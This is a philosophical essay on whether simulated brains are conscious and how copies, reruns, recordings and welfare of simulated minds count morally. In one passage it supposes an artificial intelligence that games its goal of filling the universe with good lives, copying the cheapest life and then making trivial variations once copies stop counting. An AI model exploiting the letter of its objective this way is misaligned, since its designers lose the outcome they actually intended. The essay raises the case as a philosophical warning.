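Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon system called Robot, organized exactly like a certain patient's brain, feels nothing. Chalmers then reasons as follows:

1. A surgeon replaces one of the patient's neurons with a chip that responds to incoming signals exactly as the neuron did. The rest of the brain carries on as before, and so does the patient's behavior.
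2. The surgeon continues until every neuron is a chip. The patient is now the same kind of system as Robot, and so feels nothing.
3. Somewhere along the way, the patient's experience must have either vanished at once or faded.
4. If it vanished at once, swapping a single neuron could switch a whole field of experience on and off. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.
5. If it faded, there was a halfway stage, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims about the bright red uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache, but he sees only pale pink and feels only a twinge. Joe is rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
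6. Both possibilities are very hard to believe, so Robot was probably conscious after all.

The philosopher John Searle imagined a different halfway stage, in which the patient knows he is going blind and tries to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that such horror would have to show up in the workings of the brain, but the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before. Some people with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind, but unlike Joe, they have impaired reasoning.

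Mogensen, in *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, appeals to vagueness instead. There is no single hair whose loss makes a man bald, and there may likewise be no definite answer to whether a patient with half their neurons replaced is conscious. If so, experience could be absent once every neuron has been replaced, without having faded or stopped at a particular neuron. This avoids the case of Joe, but it means accepting that there is sometimes no fact about whether someone feels anything, and it is hard to imagine being in that state.

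Even if Robot is conscious, it might see blue where the patient sees red. Chalmers answers this with a second argument, the one behind the access test that Saad and Bradley propose for new digital minds. He divides the replacement into ten equal stages. Ten unnoticeable changes can't lead from red to blue, so at least one stage must make a noticeable difference. The surgeon installs the chips for that stage beside the neurons they would replace, with a switch between the two. Each time someone flips the switch, the apple on the patient's desk would change from looking red to looking blue, or back. But both circuits affect the rest of the brain in the same way, so the patient would notice nothing, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers finds these "dancing qualia" even less credible than fading ones.

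Chalmers says these arguments make his conclusion plausible but don't prove it. Performing the surgery wouldn't prove it either, because a patient whose chips worked as described would report no change whether or not the report was true. The second argument also leaves a small gap. It doesn't rule out that running a mind slowly changes how things feel, because a circuit that runs 65 times slower than a brain can't simply be plugged into one. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to make this difference when nothing else does.

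The step from Robot to an ordinary computer is larger. Robot has a chip for every neuron, whereas a program may store its neurons as numbers in memory and update them in turn. Chalmers extends the series to cover this case. Tiny workers replace the neurons, then take over one another's jobs until a single worker does everything using written records. If the causal pattern survives, the whole system should still have the experiences, though the worker need not. Many people would sooner give up the principle than accept this conclusion. Chalmers points out that it is just as surprising that a mass of neurons feels anything.

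### Trolleys, zombies and Vulcans

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers concludes that a perfect simulation of a human brain has the same sort of consciousness as the original. He says it would not be acceptable to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human, and asks anyone tempted to disagree to imagine that we are simulated and that our simulators could save one of their own by killing five of us. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that simulated people count for less because they live inside someone else's computer, but it does little to answer someone who doubts that simulated people feel anything, because when we imagine ourselves as simulated, we assume that we are still conscious.

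Another case tests whether consciousness matters morally. A runaway trolley will kill one conscious human unless the driver switches it to a track where it will kill five philosophical zombies, beings that resemble humans as closely as possible but have no inner life. Most people Chalmers has polled have said that the driver should switch, which suggests that consciousness matters, though this doesn't show that nothing else does. When the choice is between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies, some people would save the zombies, perhaps because intelligent behavior seems to deserve some regard. Chalmers wavers about this case, but still holds that a being that could never be conscious has no moral status.

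The philosopher Peter Singer, following Jeremy Bentham, sets the stricter condition that a being's interests count only if it can suffer or enjoy things. Chalmers tests this with a philosophical Vulcan, a more extreme version of the unemotional Mr. Spock in *Star Trek*. The Vulcan sees, thinks and pursues science, and may want to help other people, but never feels pleasure, pain or any other good or bad feeling. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill the Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work.

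This verdict is compatible with the idea that welfare is what counts, since the Vulcan wants to go on living and death would frustrate that desire. So Chalmers imagines a Vulcan who is also indifferent to living or dying, and gives the same answer. I find that answer much less secure, because it is hard to say what this Vulcan would lose. The Vulcan who wants to live is a stronger case, and it bears directly on the proposal to remove a simulated person's capacity for pain. Suppose an operator went further and removed all her good and bad feelings but left her thoughts and plans. On Singer's view, she would no longer matter for her own sake, and the operator could delete her as freely as any other file. Chalmers's case suggests that the operator would make her life much poorer but would not gain any right to end it.

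### What a computer might leave out

All of this assumes that a simulated brain is conscious. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, doubts it, and begins by questioning whether a chip can be a "perfect" replacement for a neuron. The chip might respond a thousandth of a second later, and there is no obvious point at which a copy becomes exact enough to count as perfect. As a surgeon replaces more neurons, such differences will add up and the patient's behavior will change slightly too. Since the replacement argument depends on behavior staying the same, Godfrey-Smith thinks it gives no reason to believe that experience would be unaffected.

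Timing may matter a great deal to consciousness. Godfrey-Smith draws on the work of Bruno van Swinderen, who studies fly brains. Besides the sharp pulses that neurons send each other, brains contain slower electrical rhythms that spread over large areas. The rhythms make some neurons more likely to fire, and the firing alters the rhythms. Which group of cells a neuron acts with depends on when it fires. Godfrey-Smith bets that experience depends on the pulses and rhythms together. A computer can calculate the rhythm's strength at every point and store the results, but he thinks this only represents the rhythm, and that experience would require a physical version of it with its parts related in the right way.

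Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that brains are too noisy to rely on perfect timing. Any neuron could easily have fired slightly later, and the person would still have behaved like a human. A simulation therefore only needs to be accurate to within that noise. Chalmers also argues that a computer does more than represent the rhythm, because its parts actually affect one another in a pattern that matches the rhythm at some level of abstraction. The two philosophers disagree about which level matters for consciousness.

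Chalmers has the stronger argument about timing. If a patient's experience faded almost to nothing while his reports arrived a few milliseconds late, he would still be wildly wrong about what he felt. But Godfrey-Smith's point about physical rhythms still holds. If the copy lacks some of the brain's workings, someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology can say that those workings produced the feeling. In 2024 Chalmers expected that surgeons might replace neurons in the coming decades and so provide evidence. If patients reported that their experience was fading, that would be strong evidence against functionalism, the view that the right organization is enough for a mind. Reports that nothing had changed would persuade only people who already believed that a patient with a half-silicon brain could tell whether his experience had faded.

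In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (January 2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues more broadly that what a brain does can't be separated from what it is. Computer designers deliberately keep software and hardware apart so that the same program can run on different machines, but brains did not evolve to make this possible. Some neurons, for example, seem to fire to clear waste from their own metabolism. A chip that exactly replaced one of these would also need a metabolism, so Seth thinks the replacement argument fails at the first neuron.

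Chalmers anticipated a version of this objection in 1995. If silicon can't do what neurons do, then no silicon system shares our functional organization, and the principle doesn't apply to silicon. This saves the principle but doesn't help the institute, which needs the principle to apply to its computer.

Seth also proposes a reason why life might matter to consciousness. A brain's main task is to keep its body alive by predicting and regulating things like heart rate and blood oxygen. Moods and emotions are how this regulation feels, and they are good or bad because things can go well or badly for the body. The regulation extends down to the chemistry of each cell, which constantly rebuilds itself. A simulated woman has a heartbeat in her program, but nothing in the computer has to keep itself alive in this way. On Seth's view, simulating her does not create experience, just as simulating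 a rainstorm does not make anything wet.

The rainstorm comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because a simulated pocket calculator does add, even though a simulated storm doesn't wet the floor. Whether a simulated brain feels depends on whether feeling is more like addition or more like wetness, which is the point in dispute. Seth accepts that simulation would be enough if consciousness were itself a computation. He also says that he has no conclusive argument that life matters to consciousness, and that his is a minority view. His best evidence is that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. However, until recently nothing that wasn't alive could do much that minds do, so we have had few chances to find consciousness without life.

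### What experts expect

Opinions differ widely. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, gives a 10 percent probability that roughly humanlike experience is possible in a simulation. By contrast, the experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed in early 2025 gave a median probability of 90 percent that some computer system could in principle have experiences. They thought it 73 percent likely that someone will eventually create such a "digital mind", counting only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. Their median estimates were 20 percent by 2030, 40 percent by 2040, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. Many respondents allowed for the chance that a catastrophe would come first.

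The experts also compared types of system.

| Type of system | Could have experiences in principle (median) | Will be the first digital mind (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning system, such as a language model | 70% | 50% |
| Other, such as brain-inspired or quantum hardware | 85% | 10% |
| None, because nobody will ever create one | n/a | 20% |

Of the possible kinds of artificial mind, experts find it easiest to believe that brain simulations could be conscious. But brain simulations are far behind in practice, because companies are already building machine learning systems and earlier brain simulation projects fell short of their goals. Brain simulations are therefore unlikely to be the first artificial minds anyone has to make decisions about.

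These figures are probably too high, since many of the experts already took digital minds seriously. Caviola and Saad also cite a 2020 survey in which 36 percent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned toward functionalism about consciousness, more than any rival view got but far below 88 percent.

### Why an imitation is weaker evidence

A language model trained on a woman's letters might describe her grief as movingly as an emulation of her would. But the replacement argument supports only the claim that the emulation is conscious. It starts with someone who is certainly conscious and preserves the organization of her brain at every step. No such steps lead from her brain to the language model, which produces similar words through a different internal process.

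What a language model says about its feelings is also weaker evidence than what an emulation says. People usually say they are in pain because they are, and an emulation copies the mechanism that leads from the pain to the sentence. A language model learns from billions of sentences by people who had feelings, so it would produce the same words whether or not it had any feelings itself. When we think a language model is conscious, we are responding to its language. Seth points out that nobody seems to think AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is conscious, although its internal workings are rather similar to a language model's.

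Some of the experts noted that a machine learning system could in principle approximate any computation a brain performs, so the language model's words don't show that it isn't conscious. Reports from a system called an "emulation" aren't always better evidence. If engineers didn't know how part of a brain worked and filled the gap with a program trained to produce the right output, as Eon did for its fly's legs, reports that came through that part would be as doubtful as the language model's. And if Seth is right, even the most faithful emulation on an ordinary computer would fluently describe feelings it didn't have.

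### Acting without knowing

The institute can't wait for philosophers to agree. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Anders Sandberg (2014) advises treating an emulation as though it had the mental properties of its original, which doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability. He applies a principle of analogy to virtual animals. If it is cruel to pinch a living mouse's tail, "the same cruel impulse" is present in pinching an emulated one's, according to a passage quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. For the woman in the grant case, the obvious model is an adult human research subject, with all the same protections.

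This rule is easy to follow, and it seems right when it only inconveniences researchers. It is less useful when helping a simulated mind means not helping someone else. Suppose an emulated mouse has a 50 percent chance of feeling pain. Using it in place of a living mouse would halve the expected suffering, but under a strict analogy the two experiments would be equally bad.

An expected-value rule accounts for such differences by multiplying the probability that a being is conscious by the welfare at stake. In Chalmers's choice between five simulated people and one ordinary human, the rule favors the five only if the chance that they are conscious is above 20 percent. At 88 percent, their deaths count as 4.4 expected deaths, and at Godfrey-Smith's 10 percent, as 0.5. Chalmers's confident answer therefore depends on his confidence that the simulated people are conscious.

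Under this rule, doubt about whether a simulated person is conscious reduces the expected good and the expected bad in their life by the same proportion. If running the woman's life has an expected value of 64 units assuming that she is conscious, a 10 percent chance of consciousness reduces it to 6.4. An expected value of −64 would become −6.4. Because the doubt never turns a negative value positive, an operator can't excuse a miserable simulation by saying that it probably feels nothing. But the doubt does change how the woman's life compares with other uses of the money, such as treating hospital patients, who are certainly conscious.

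The rule becomes alarming when the numbers are large. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, start with insects, of which there are about 10¹⁹. If each had a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, their combined capacity would be more than a thousand times that of all humanity. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong apply the same arithmetic to computers. They imagine people living modestly as janitors on a planet covered in server farms, which together have a 1 percent chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful minds. The expected number of blissful minds is then a trillion, over a hundred times the number of people alive.

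Being cautious doesn't settle how to treat a being that may or may not be conscious. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that we should err toward treating it as sentient. He opens a book on the subject with Kate Bainbridge, a patient who spent months in agony on a breathing tube without sedation because her doctors wrongly thought she was unconscious. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask what a cautious person should do if a trolley will kill either their neighbor or ten million ants. That person could be cautious about harming the ants or about sacrificing a human for creatures that may feel nothing. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong take no side on whether we should accept that humans matter far less than we thought or reject any principle that implies it.

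The server farms are troubling partly because the chances that each mind is conscious aren't independent. If a thousand patients each have a 1 percent chance of recovering with a drug, about ten of them will probably recover. But if the doubt is whether software can feel anything, then either all hundred trillion minds are conscious or none are, and there is a 99 percent chance that the janitors are giving up their lives for nobody. Refusing that sacrifice seems reasonable, but running a hundred trillion lives of torment at the same odds doesn't, because leaving the servers off would require no comparable sacrifice from anyone. A small chance of consciousness can therefore be enough reason to forbid cruelty but not enough to demand great sacrifices from people who are certainly conscious.

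## Whether copies, recordings and repeat runs count

A hundred trillion simulated minds could be a hundred trillion different people, or one person whose program runs a hundred trillion times. The repeats would be much easier to create, because an operator with one working emulation only needs to copy a file. Whether they would be as valuable as that many different lives, or as terrible if the life were a bad one, depends on how we should count identical lives.

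### One life many times, or many lives once

Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines a group of 21-year-olds with a fatal illness that has spared their brains. There is just time to scan them before they die, and an operator can then continue their lives in software. The operator has four options:

- run one patient, Alice, N times in parallel on different computers
- run Alice N times in series on one computer
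- run N different patients once each, in parallel
- run N different patients once each, in series

Each program is sealed off from the outside world and includes surroundings rich enough to make the life good. The repeat runs of Alice use the same list of random numbers, so they match in every detail, and no Alice knows about the others. Nobody outside watches the lives or gains anything from them.

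Kent sees no reason to care whether the lives run in parallel or in series, provided that all of them will finish. An institute with uncertain funding cannot be sure that they will. Suppose it plans ten different lives of 80 years, but the money runs out after it has simulated 300 years of life in total. If the lives run in parallel, all ten are cut short at 30 years. If they run in series, three people live the full 80 years, a fourth is cut short at 60, and the other six never exist.

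Choosing between running one person many times and running many different people is harder. If each run has value V, then N runs have value NV whoever lives them, so the operator should choose the cheapest option, which is to copy Alice. Kent describes two intuitions against this. According to *replication inferiority*, N runs of Alice are worth less than N different lives. According to *replication futility*, N runs of Alice are worth no more than one.

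Someone might believe in futility, the view that repeating a simulated life adds nothing, because they think all the runs are one life. If a mind is nothing more than information processing, it may not matter how many machines carry it out. It is also hard to count the machines, since each wire in a computer could be seen as several thinner wires side by side. But someone who thinks each run has its own experiences can believe in futility too. They can hold that once the universe contains a person's life, running it again adds nothing, even for that person.

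Under Futility, it would matter whether the runs happen one after another or all at once. If all ten of the institute's lives are Alice's, running them in series completes her 80 years before the money runs out, and abandoning the fourth run loses nothing of value because it only repeats the earlier ones. If they run in parallel, all ten stop at year 30 and nobody ever lives the other 50 years.

The case for inferiority is less clear-cut. A repeated life can't be worth less for the reason an eleventh orange is, which is that we have had enough oranges. Nobody gets tired of Alices they never meet, and Alice doesn't remember her other lives, so she can't tire of them either. Kent still finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices are as good as a billion different people. If someone had promised him another year of life, he would also feel little extra gratitude for a promise to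 run that same year several times. Fairness may play a part, since it seems unjust to give Alice N lives when N people could have one each. Fairness is a reason to choose different people when they are available, but it doesn't show that a second Alice is worth less than the first.

Kent also looks for support in Parfit, who imagined a machine that destroys a person and builds two replicas. Parfit thought this about as good as ordinary survival, although the replicas would live twice as many years between them, so he can't have given the extra years much weight. This is weak evidence about Alice, because Parfit was asking what the original person should hope for rather than how much good the world contains.

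### How different is different enough

Real copies would rarely match perfectly. Kent imagines a run in which a glitch briefly changes the shade of one pixel in Alice's visual field, with no later effects. The glitch barely changes the value of her life, so if an identical run adds nothing, a run with one glitch adds almost nothing. This extends futility from perfect copies to near copies. The problem is that each further tiny change also makes little difference, yet enough of them would turn Alice's life into Bob's. The discount therefore has to shrink gradually as lives become more different, which requires a way to measure how different they are.

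A vague answer about whether identical lives count separately could lead to bad outcomes. Suppose an artificial intelligence tries to fill the universe with as many good emulated lives as possible. Without further instructions, it will find the good human life that takes the fewest resources to emulate and run copies of it everywhere. If its designers tell it that identical lives don't count separately, it will produce trivial variations on that life. To prevent this, the designers need a formula for the distance between any two lives and a rule for how the value of a whole set of lives depends on those distances. Kent doesn't have the formula or the rule, and knows of nobody who claims to have them.

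A formula that values near copies less would be dangerous, because it might rate some existing people as near copies of one another. Kent suggests treating the distance between any two people alive today as infinite for practical purposes, and warns that arguments for other measures may be disguised attempts to dehumanize some group. This protects people, but it is hard to know whether it should also cover worker ants or sheep. It also might not hold forever, because if possible lives vary only within limits, a large enough population must contain two that are nearly alike.

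### Whether two identical brains have two experiences

Kent leaves open whether repeat runs have experiences of their own. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that they do. On his view, *Duplication*, two brains in exactly the same conscious state produce two streams of experience that feel exactly alike. On the opposing view, *Unification*, both brains produce the same single stream.

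Bostrom's main argument against Unification is that it conflicts with our ability to cause pain. If Unification is true, copying a brain in agony adds no agony, and torturing someone adds no pain if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already exists somewhere. If the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely, chance processes will almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause pain or pleasure, which is a good reason to reject it. It would also make experience depend strangely on distant events. Your brain might start producing experience late this evening, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop two minutes later.

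Zuboff (1990) argues in *One Self* that you and your duplicate would be the same person. In his thought experiment, the two of you lie unconscious side by side while someone swaps your bodies piece by piece. You don't seem to switch places at any stage, yet by the end you seem to have done so. Zuboff concludes that one person is in both places and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that each brain supports a stream of experience at every moment, whatever happens to personal identity, so there are two streams throughout.

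This argument is only about how many experiences there are. Someone could accept that a thousand runs contain a thousand experiences and still deny that the last 999 matter. But if the universe is infinite and every possible experience already occurs somewhere, that position implies that no experience we cause has any value. Someone who holds it could avoid this conclusion by ignoring copies in distant galaxies, but would then have to explain why a copy in the next room makes a person's life redundant when a copy in another galaxy doesn't.

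Bostrom also asks when one mind becomes two. He imagines a computer made of copper wire that runs a conscious program. Someone imagines a plane running lengthwise through every wire, then slides a thin insulating sheet into that plane, then pulls the halves apart to make two computers. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and the halves already work independently before anyone separates them, so the second mind must appear when the insulation goes in. Before that, current blocked in one half of a wire would have flowed through the other half. Afterwards, each half would respond separately if its inputs changed. For the same reason, thin wires side by side form one machine as long as current blocked in one would flow through the others. Bostrom argues that if the insulation lets signals across at random, the number of experiences may not be a whole number.

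The moral importance of backup hardware would depend on what it duplicates. A machine that doubles each logic gate and immediately merges the results still has one mind, because a single gate is far too simple to support experience. But running a simulated person's whole program on two separate machines, in case one fails, creates two streams of experience, and any pain occurs in both.

Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes an organization that runs 100 identical simulations of our world and has nearly run out of money. It can keep one simulation and shut down the other 99, or take a gamble with a 1 percent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 percent chance of losing them all. If every copy counts equally, the options are equally good, because each saves one copy on average. Wei Dai prefers to keep one for certain and guesses that most people would agree.

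Ordinary caution doesn't explain this preference. One commenter points out that people are cautious with money because their first $100 does more for them than their last $100. To be cautious about copies for the same reason, one must already think that the first copy matters more than the hundredth. Another commenter supposes that someone else is certain to keep 50 more copies running, in which case the gamble looks no worse than the safe option. Even then, it would seem wrong for the organization to switch off all 100 simulations and spend the money on its own enjoyment, which would be harmless if all that mattered was that one copy survived.

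### Suffering that happens twice

In the earlier example of a fault that goes uncorrected for a weekend, the thousand fast copies suffer for a total of 7,000 years only if each copy counts separately. If the copies are identical and Unification is true, the total is 7 years, and the operator did no further harm by starting the other 999.

Few people will believe that, and the reasons for discounting happy copies don't apply well to miserable ones. A billion different people may make a more interesting universe than a billion Alices, but lack of variety isn't why people object to torture. Kent's point about glitches makes futility harder still to accept for miserable copies. If an exact rerun of an hour's torture did no harm, a rerun with one pixel changed would do almost none, so an operator could torture a thousand very slightly different Alices and do little more wrong than by torturing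 one.

It seems better to count every run of a life in full, whether it is good or bad, and to treat variety and fairness as separate reasons for preferring different people to repeats of the same person. Discounting only the repeats of good experiences has a strange result for mixed lives. Suppose Alice's life contains 100 units of good and 20 of bad, so the first run is worth 80. If repeating the good adds nothing, each further run makes the world worse by 20. After four repeats the total is zero, although all five Alices are glad to be alive.

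Repeats could also happen unintentionally. In *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, Regehr describes Time Warp, a technique for speeding up large simulations. Several processors each handle part of the simulated world, and some run ahead of the others. If a processor receives a late message that should have affected events it has already simulated, the program returns to an earlier state and runs that stretch again. A woman in that part of the world could break her leg, be returned to a state before the injury, and break it again, remembering only the second break. If Bostrom is right, the forgotten pain was as real as the remembered pain, and an operator has a reason to choose a slower method that avoids reruns.

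### From torture to random bytes

All these cases involve programs that run. A forum user called asr, in *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, starts with an obvious wrong and moves by small steps to something that looks completely innocent:

- **A.** Kidnappers scan John Smith's brain, torture him, and then restore his mind and body so that no trace remains.
- **B.** They run a simulation of the scanned brain undergoing ten seconds of torture, over and over.
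- **C.** They store every step of that simulation on disk, then load the steps into memory one after another without calculating anything.
- **D.** They do the same with encrypted data after losing the key. The key is short, so only one way of decoding the data makes sense.
- **E.** They encrypt the data with a random key as long as the data itself.

In E, the computer just writes random bytes to memory, and with a different key the same bytes could decode to a happy brain. So if A is wrong and E is harmless, there must be a moral difference somewhere in between. (By asr's rough estimate, the recording would take up 120 petabytes per second, which would be expensive but not unthinkable.)

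Many of the replies draw the line between B and C, because the torture happened when the computer calculated it and a replay only moves the results around. This is reasonable. Each state in a running simulation causes the next, so the victim would feel something else if the torturer did something else, whereas changing one step of a replay has no effect on the step after it. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons applies only to systems that share the brain's pattern of cause and effect, which a replay lacks. Bostrom's copper computer also supports this line, because the number of minds in it depends on what would have happened with different inputs.

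Anyone who thinks the replay in C hurts John Smith has to put the line between harmful and harmless cases somewhere after C. The encrypted cases offer no natural place for it, because one could lengthen the key bit by bit until D turned into E.

The line between B and C is not perfectly sharp either. asr imagines a machine that randomly chooses, at each step, whether to calculate the next state or load a saved copy of it. The states are the same either way and no outside observer could tell which the machine did, so it seems odd for a moral difference to depend on it. One commenter compares running this machine to playing Russian roulette, which is wrong because of what might happen. Lookup tables blur the line further. A program could look up the whole brain's response in one giant table, or use a separate table for each region, neuron or logic gate. Looking up a single gate's output is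 hardly different from computing it.

Another commenter points out that two programs could go through exactly the same steps even though one contains extra instructions for situations that never arise. If a replay feels nothing because it couldn't have responded to different inputs, then instructions that never run could determine whether a program feels anything. That is hard to believe, but so is the alternative, that copying a recording into a memory chip hurts someone.

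An operator can still be fairly confident about some cases. Playing back a finished recording probably adds no suffering, though making it did, because someone had to run B at least once. Sharing the program is much worse than sharing the recording, since everyone who downloads the program can run B again.

### Whether running a program creates anyone

If replaying a life adds nothing because the life has already happened, perhaps running it for the first time adds nothing either. A computer that prints the first 50 million digits of pi doesn't create those digits, and switching it off only stops us from seeing more of them. A simulated world and its inhabitants might likewise exist as a mathematical structure, and the program might only let us watch them. Regehr prefers this view, partly because it removes a puzzle about programs that skip steps. A method called Hashlife can calculate a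 later state of a simple simulated world without calculating every state in between, and in principle a program might jump straight to the end. The skipped steps don't matter if the inhabitants' lives don't depend on the program.

Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, gives a related idea a mathematical form, and Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, develops it into a general view of reality. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

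1. At any moment, a person is a pattern of information that includes all her memories and current experiences. Müller calls this pattern a *self state*. It is a mathematical object, so nobody can create or destroy it.
2. The pattern has no location in any world. A brain or a computer can represent it, but the person is not any particular one of its representations.
3. What she experiences next depends only on her present pattern. The likeliest continuation is the one that an ideal method of prediction would expect from that pattern alone.

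In the simplest version, the *bit model*, a self state is a string of zeros and ones that grows by one digit at a time. The probability of a string is roughly the chance that a computer running a random program would produce it. A program ℓ digits long has a 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> chance of being chosen, so strings that a short program can produce are much more likely than others. If your state is a row of n ones, the next digit will probably be another one, and the chance of a zero is typically around 1/n. Similarly, someone whose memories describe an orderly world will probably go on experiencing one.

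If the institute's simulation is *closed*, nothing enters from outside once the program has started. When the woman is 30, her memories fit her own world very well, so she will most likely experience another ordinary day there. According to Müller, this is a fact about her pattern and would be true even if the institute had never run the program. Starting the simulation therefore didn't bring her into existence, and shutting it down leaves her essentially unaffected. On this view, the simulation only displays her life, and even running a closed simulation of torture would be unobjectionable. Müller compares this to watching a documentary about a war.

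In an *open* simulation, by contrast, researchers talk to the woman or regularly intervene in her world. The best explanation of her memories then comes to include the researchers, so their choices affect what she is likely to experience, and torturing her would be a real crime. Müller advises people either to avoid talking to a simulated person or to be nice to her.

If the theory is right that running the program creates nobody, the institute isn't to blame, but it also can't claim to have given the woman any good years. Müller questions the case for colonizing the galaxy on similar grounds, because that case assumes that settlers would create conscious lives that would not otherwise exist.

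### Objections to the view that running creates nobody

The comparison with pi works only if a person's life is like a number, which is the point in dispute. If someone wipes your diary from a hard drive, the existence of the same text somewhere among all possible texts is little comfort, because finding it would take as much work as writing it again. A commenter on Regehr's essay similarly objects that if I punch you in the face and want to know whether it hurt, telling me that every possible painful punch exists somewhere doesn't help.

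Müller can answer the complaint about punches, because people who share a world affect what happens to each other. But on this answer, whether an operator wrongs a simulated person depends entirely on whether information enters the program. An operator who designs a lifetime of torture and runs it without outside input would do nothing wrong, while one who regularly teases a contented simulated person would. Many people will be more confident that this conclusion is mistaken than they could be that the theory is right.

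The theory also makes it difficult to rescue anyone. Müller imagines an operator who puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to the house of Charlie, who lives in a closed simulation. Nothing in Charlie's pattern makes such a rabbit likely, so Charlie will probably go on living in a world without it. The figure the operator now sees on the screen is someone else, whom Müller calls a *changeling*. Presumably the same would be true if the operator sent a doctor. An operator who stepped in to end the pain in a sealed torture program would be helping a changeling and would not change the original victim's prospects.

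In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) set out their disagreement about Müller's theory. McQueen asks what its probabilities are probabilities of. If selves exist and move from pattern to pattern, a friend's self could make an unlikely move and leave you talking to a body with nobody in it. If there are only patterns, something must join some of them into one person's life. Continuity in space and time usually does this, but Müller's patterns aren't in space or time. There is a pattern for reading the next sentence, another for reading this one again and another for throwing the page away, and it is unclear what makes any of them yours.

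Müller replies that physicists use the probabilities of quantum theory very successfully without agreeing on what they mean. Müller's own theory treats "what will happen to me next?" as a basic question and leaves "me" undefined. That may be good enough for making predictions, but it is less helpful to an institute that wants to know whether the particular simulated woman it is about to switch off will be all right.

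McQueen's other objection concerns *Boltzmann brains*, which random fluctuations in a vast universe would assemble with false memories, and which would usually fall apart at once. Müller argues that even 10<sup>90</sup> such copies of your present state would give you no reason to expect to fall apart, because the number of copies doesn't affect what is likely to follow from the pattern. McQueen answers that a pattern includes more than conscious experience. In one of Müller's own examples, an insect crawls over the edge of a table, and its nervous system may register the edge before the insect is aware of it. A Boltzmann brain might similarly register the chaos around it, which would make its collapse predictable from its pattern. This objection doesn't apply to the woman in the grant case, because a budget cut in our world leaves no trace in hers.

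The bit model also implies that people go on to experience something after ordinary deaths, such as being killed by a meteorite, because every state in it has a successor. Müller suspects that surviving with one's memories intact is an artifact of the model, in which nobody can forget anything, and leaves the question to a better model that doesn't yet exist. Sienicki stresses in the exposition *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024, revised August 2026) that the rigorous results hold only for the bit model. The theory predicts that shutting down a simulation doesn't generally end its inhabitants' lives, but neither physics nor computer science independently supports this.

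Sienicki adds that the theory wouldn't settle the moral question even if it were true. A law about which states follow which doesn't determine whose welfare counts or what rights anyone has. Concluding that ending a simulation is harmless also requires premises about consciousness, welfare and identity. Being unsure about the theory also does little to justify stopping a simulation. Keeping a closed program running wastes money and electricity if Müller is right, but deleting it may deprive the woman of 50 good years if Müller is wrong. An institute that thought the theory had a 50% chance of being true would still have to weigh half of that loss against its savings.

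## How to judge the balance of good and bad in a simulated life

If the institute deletes the woman at 30, how much she loses depends on how good her next 50 years would have been. Counting each good year as one unit was a simplification, because most lives vary more from year to year. To estimate her loss more accurately, the institute has to decide what makes a year good for her and how heavily to count the bad ones.

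### What goes into the sum

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three views of welfare. Hedonists equate it with the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theorists equate it with getting what one wants, and objective list theorists also count goods such as knowledge and friendship.

For a hedonist, the sum is simple in principle. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures and pains by their intensity and duration, so a year's score is the total over all its moments. The encyclopedia's test case is a soul that must choose between 80 years of a fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If the oyster's life is long enough, simple hedonism has to favor it. An operator could face a real version of this choice between running a person and running a loop of faint pleasure for a million years. John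 Stuart Mill argued that some pleasures are higher in quality, so no amount of animal pleasure is worth as much as reading Shakespeare. Critics answer that if something besides intensity and duration makes Shakespeare better, then pleasantness isn't all that counts.

Desire theorists have to say which desires count. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but makes people want it badly every morning. If every satisfied desire improved a life, we would all have a reason to become addicted. Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole avoids this result, but those desires can be uninformed. An orphan who has lived in a monastery since early childhood might choose to remain a monk rather than become a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what those other lives are like, even though his life might go better outside.

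The woman in the grant case is in a similar position, because the institute chose the world in which she formed all her desires. Some theorists would count only what she would want if she knew all the facts. Those facts include the computer and the grant, and it is very hard to guess what she would want if she knew about them.

Critics call objective list theories elitist because the theories imply that something can benefit a person who neither wants it nor enjoys it. Hybrid theories avoid this implication by counting friendship, for example, as a benefit only if the person also enjoys or wants it.

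### A happy life in the experience machine

The theories disagree most clearly about people who are happy but deceived. Nozick's experience machine could make you feel that you were writing a great novel, without your knowing you were in a machine. A hedonist has to say that your life would go better in the machine if it gave you more pleasure. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) suggests imagining that you are the last person alive, so that duties to other people don't affect the answer. A desire theorist can object that you wanted to write a novel and haven't. An objective list theorist can add that you have achieved nothing.

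Some of our reluctance to plug in may just be reluctance to leave the life we know. The philosopher Felipe de Brigard told 72 American students that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to disconnect. Of those who learned nothing about their life outside, 54 percent wanted to leave, compared with 13 percent of those told that they were really prisoners in maximum security. Many people will accept an illusion to avoid a bad life, which suggests that contact with reality is at most one good among others. But the results don't support hedonism either, since about half of the first group would have given up a familiar life simply because it wasn't real.

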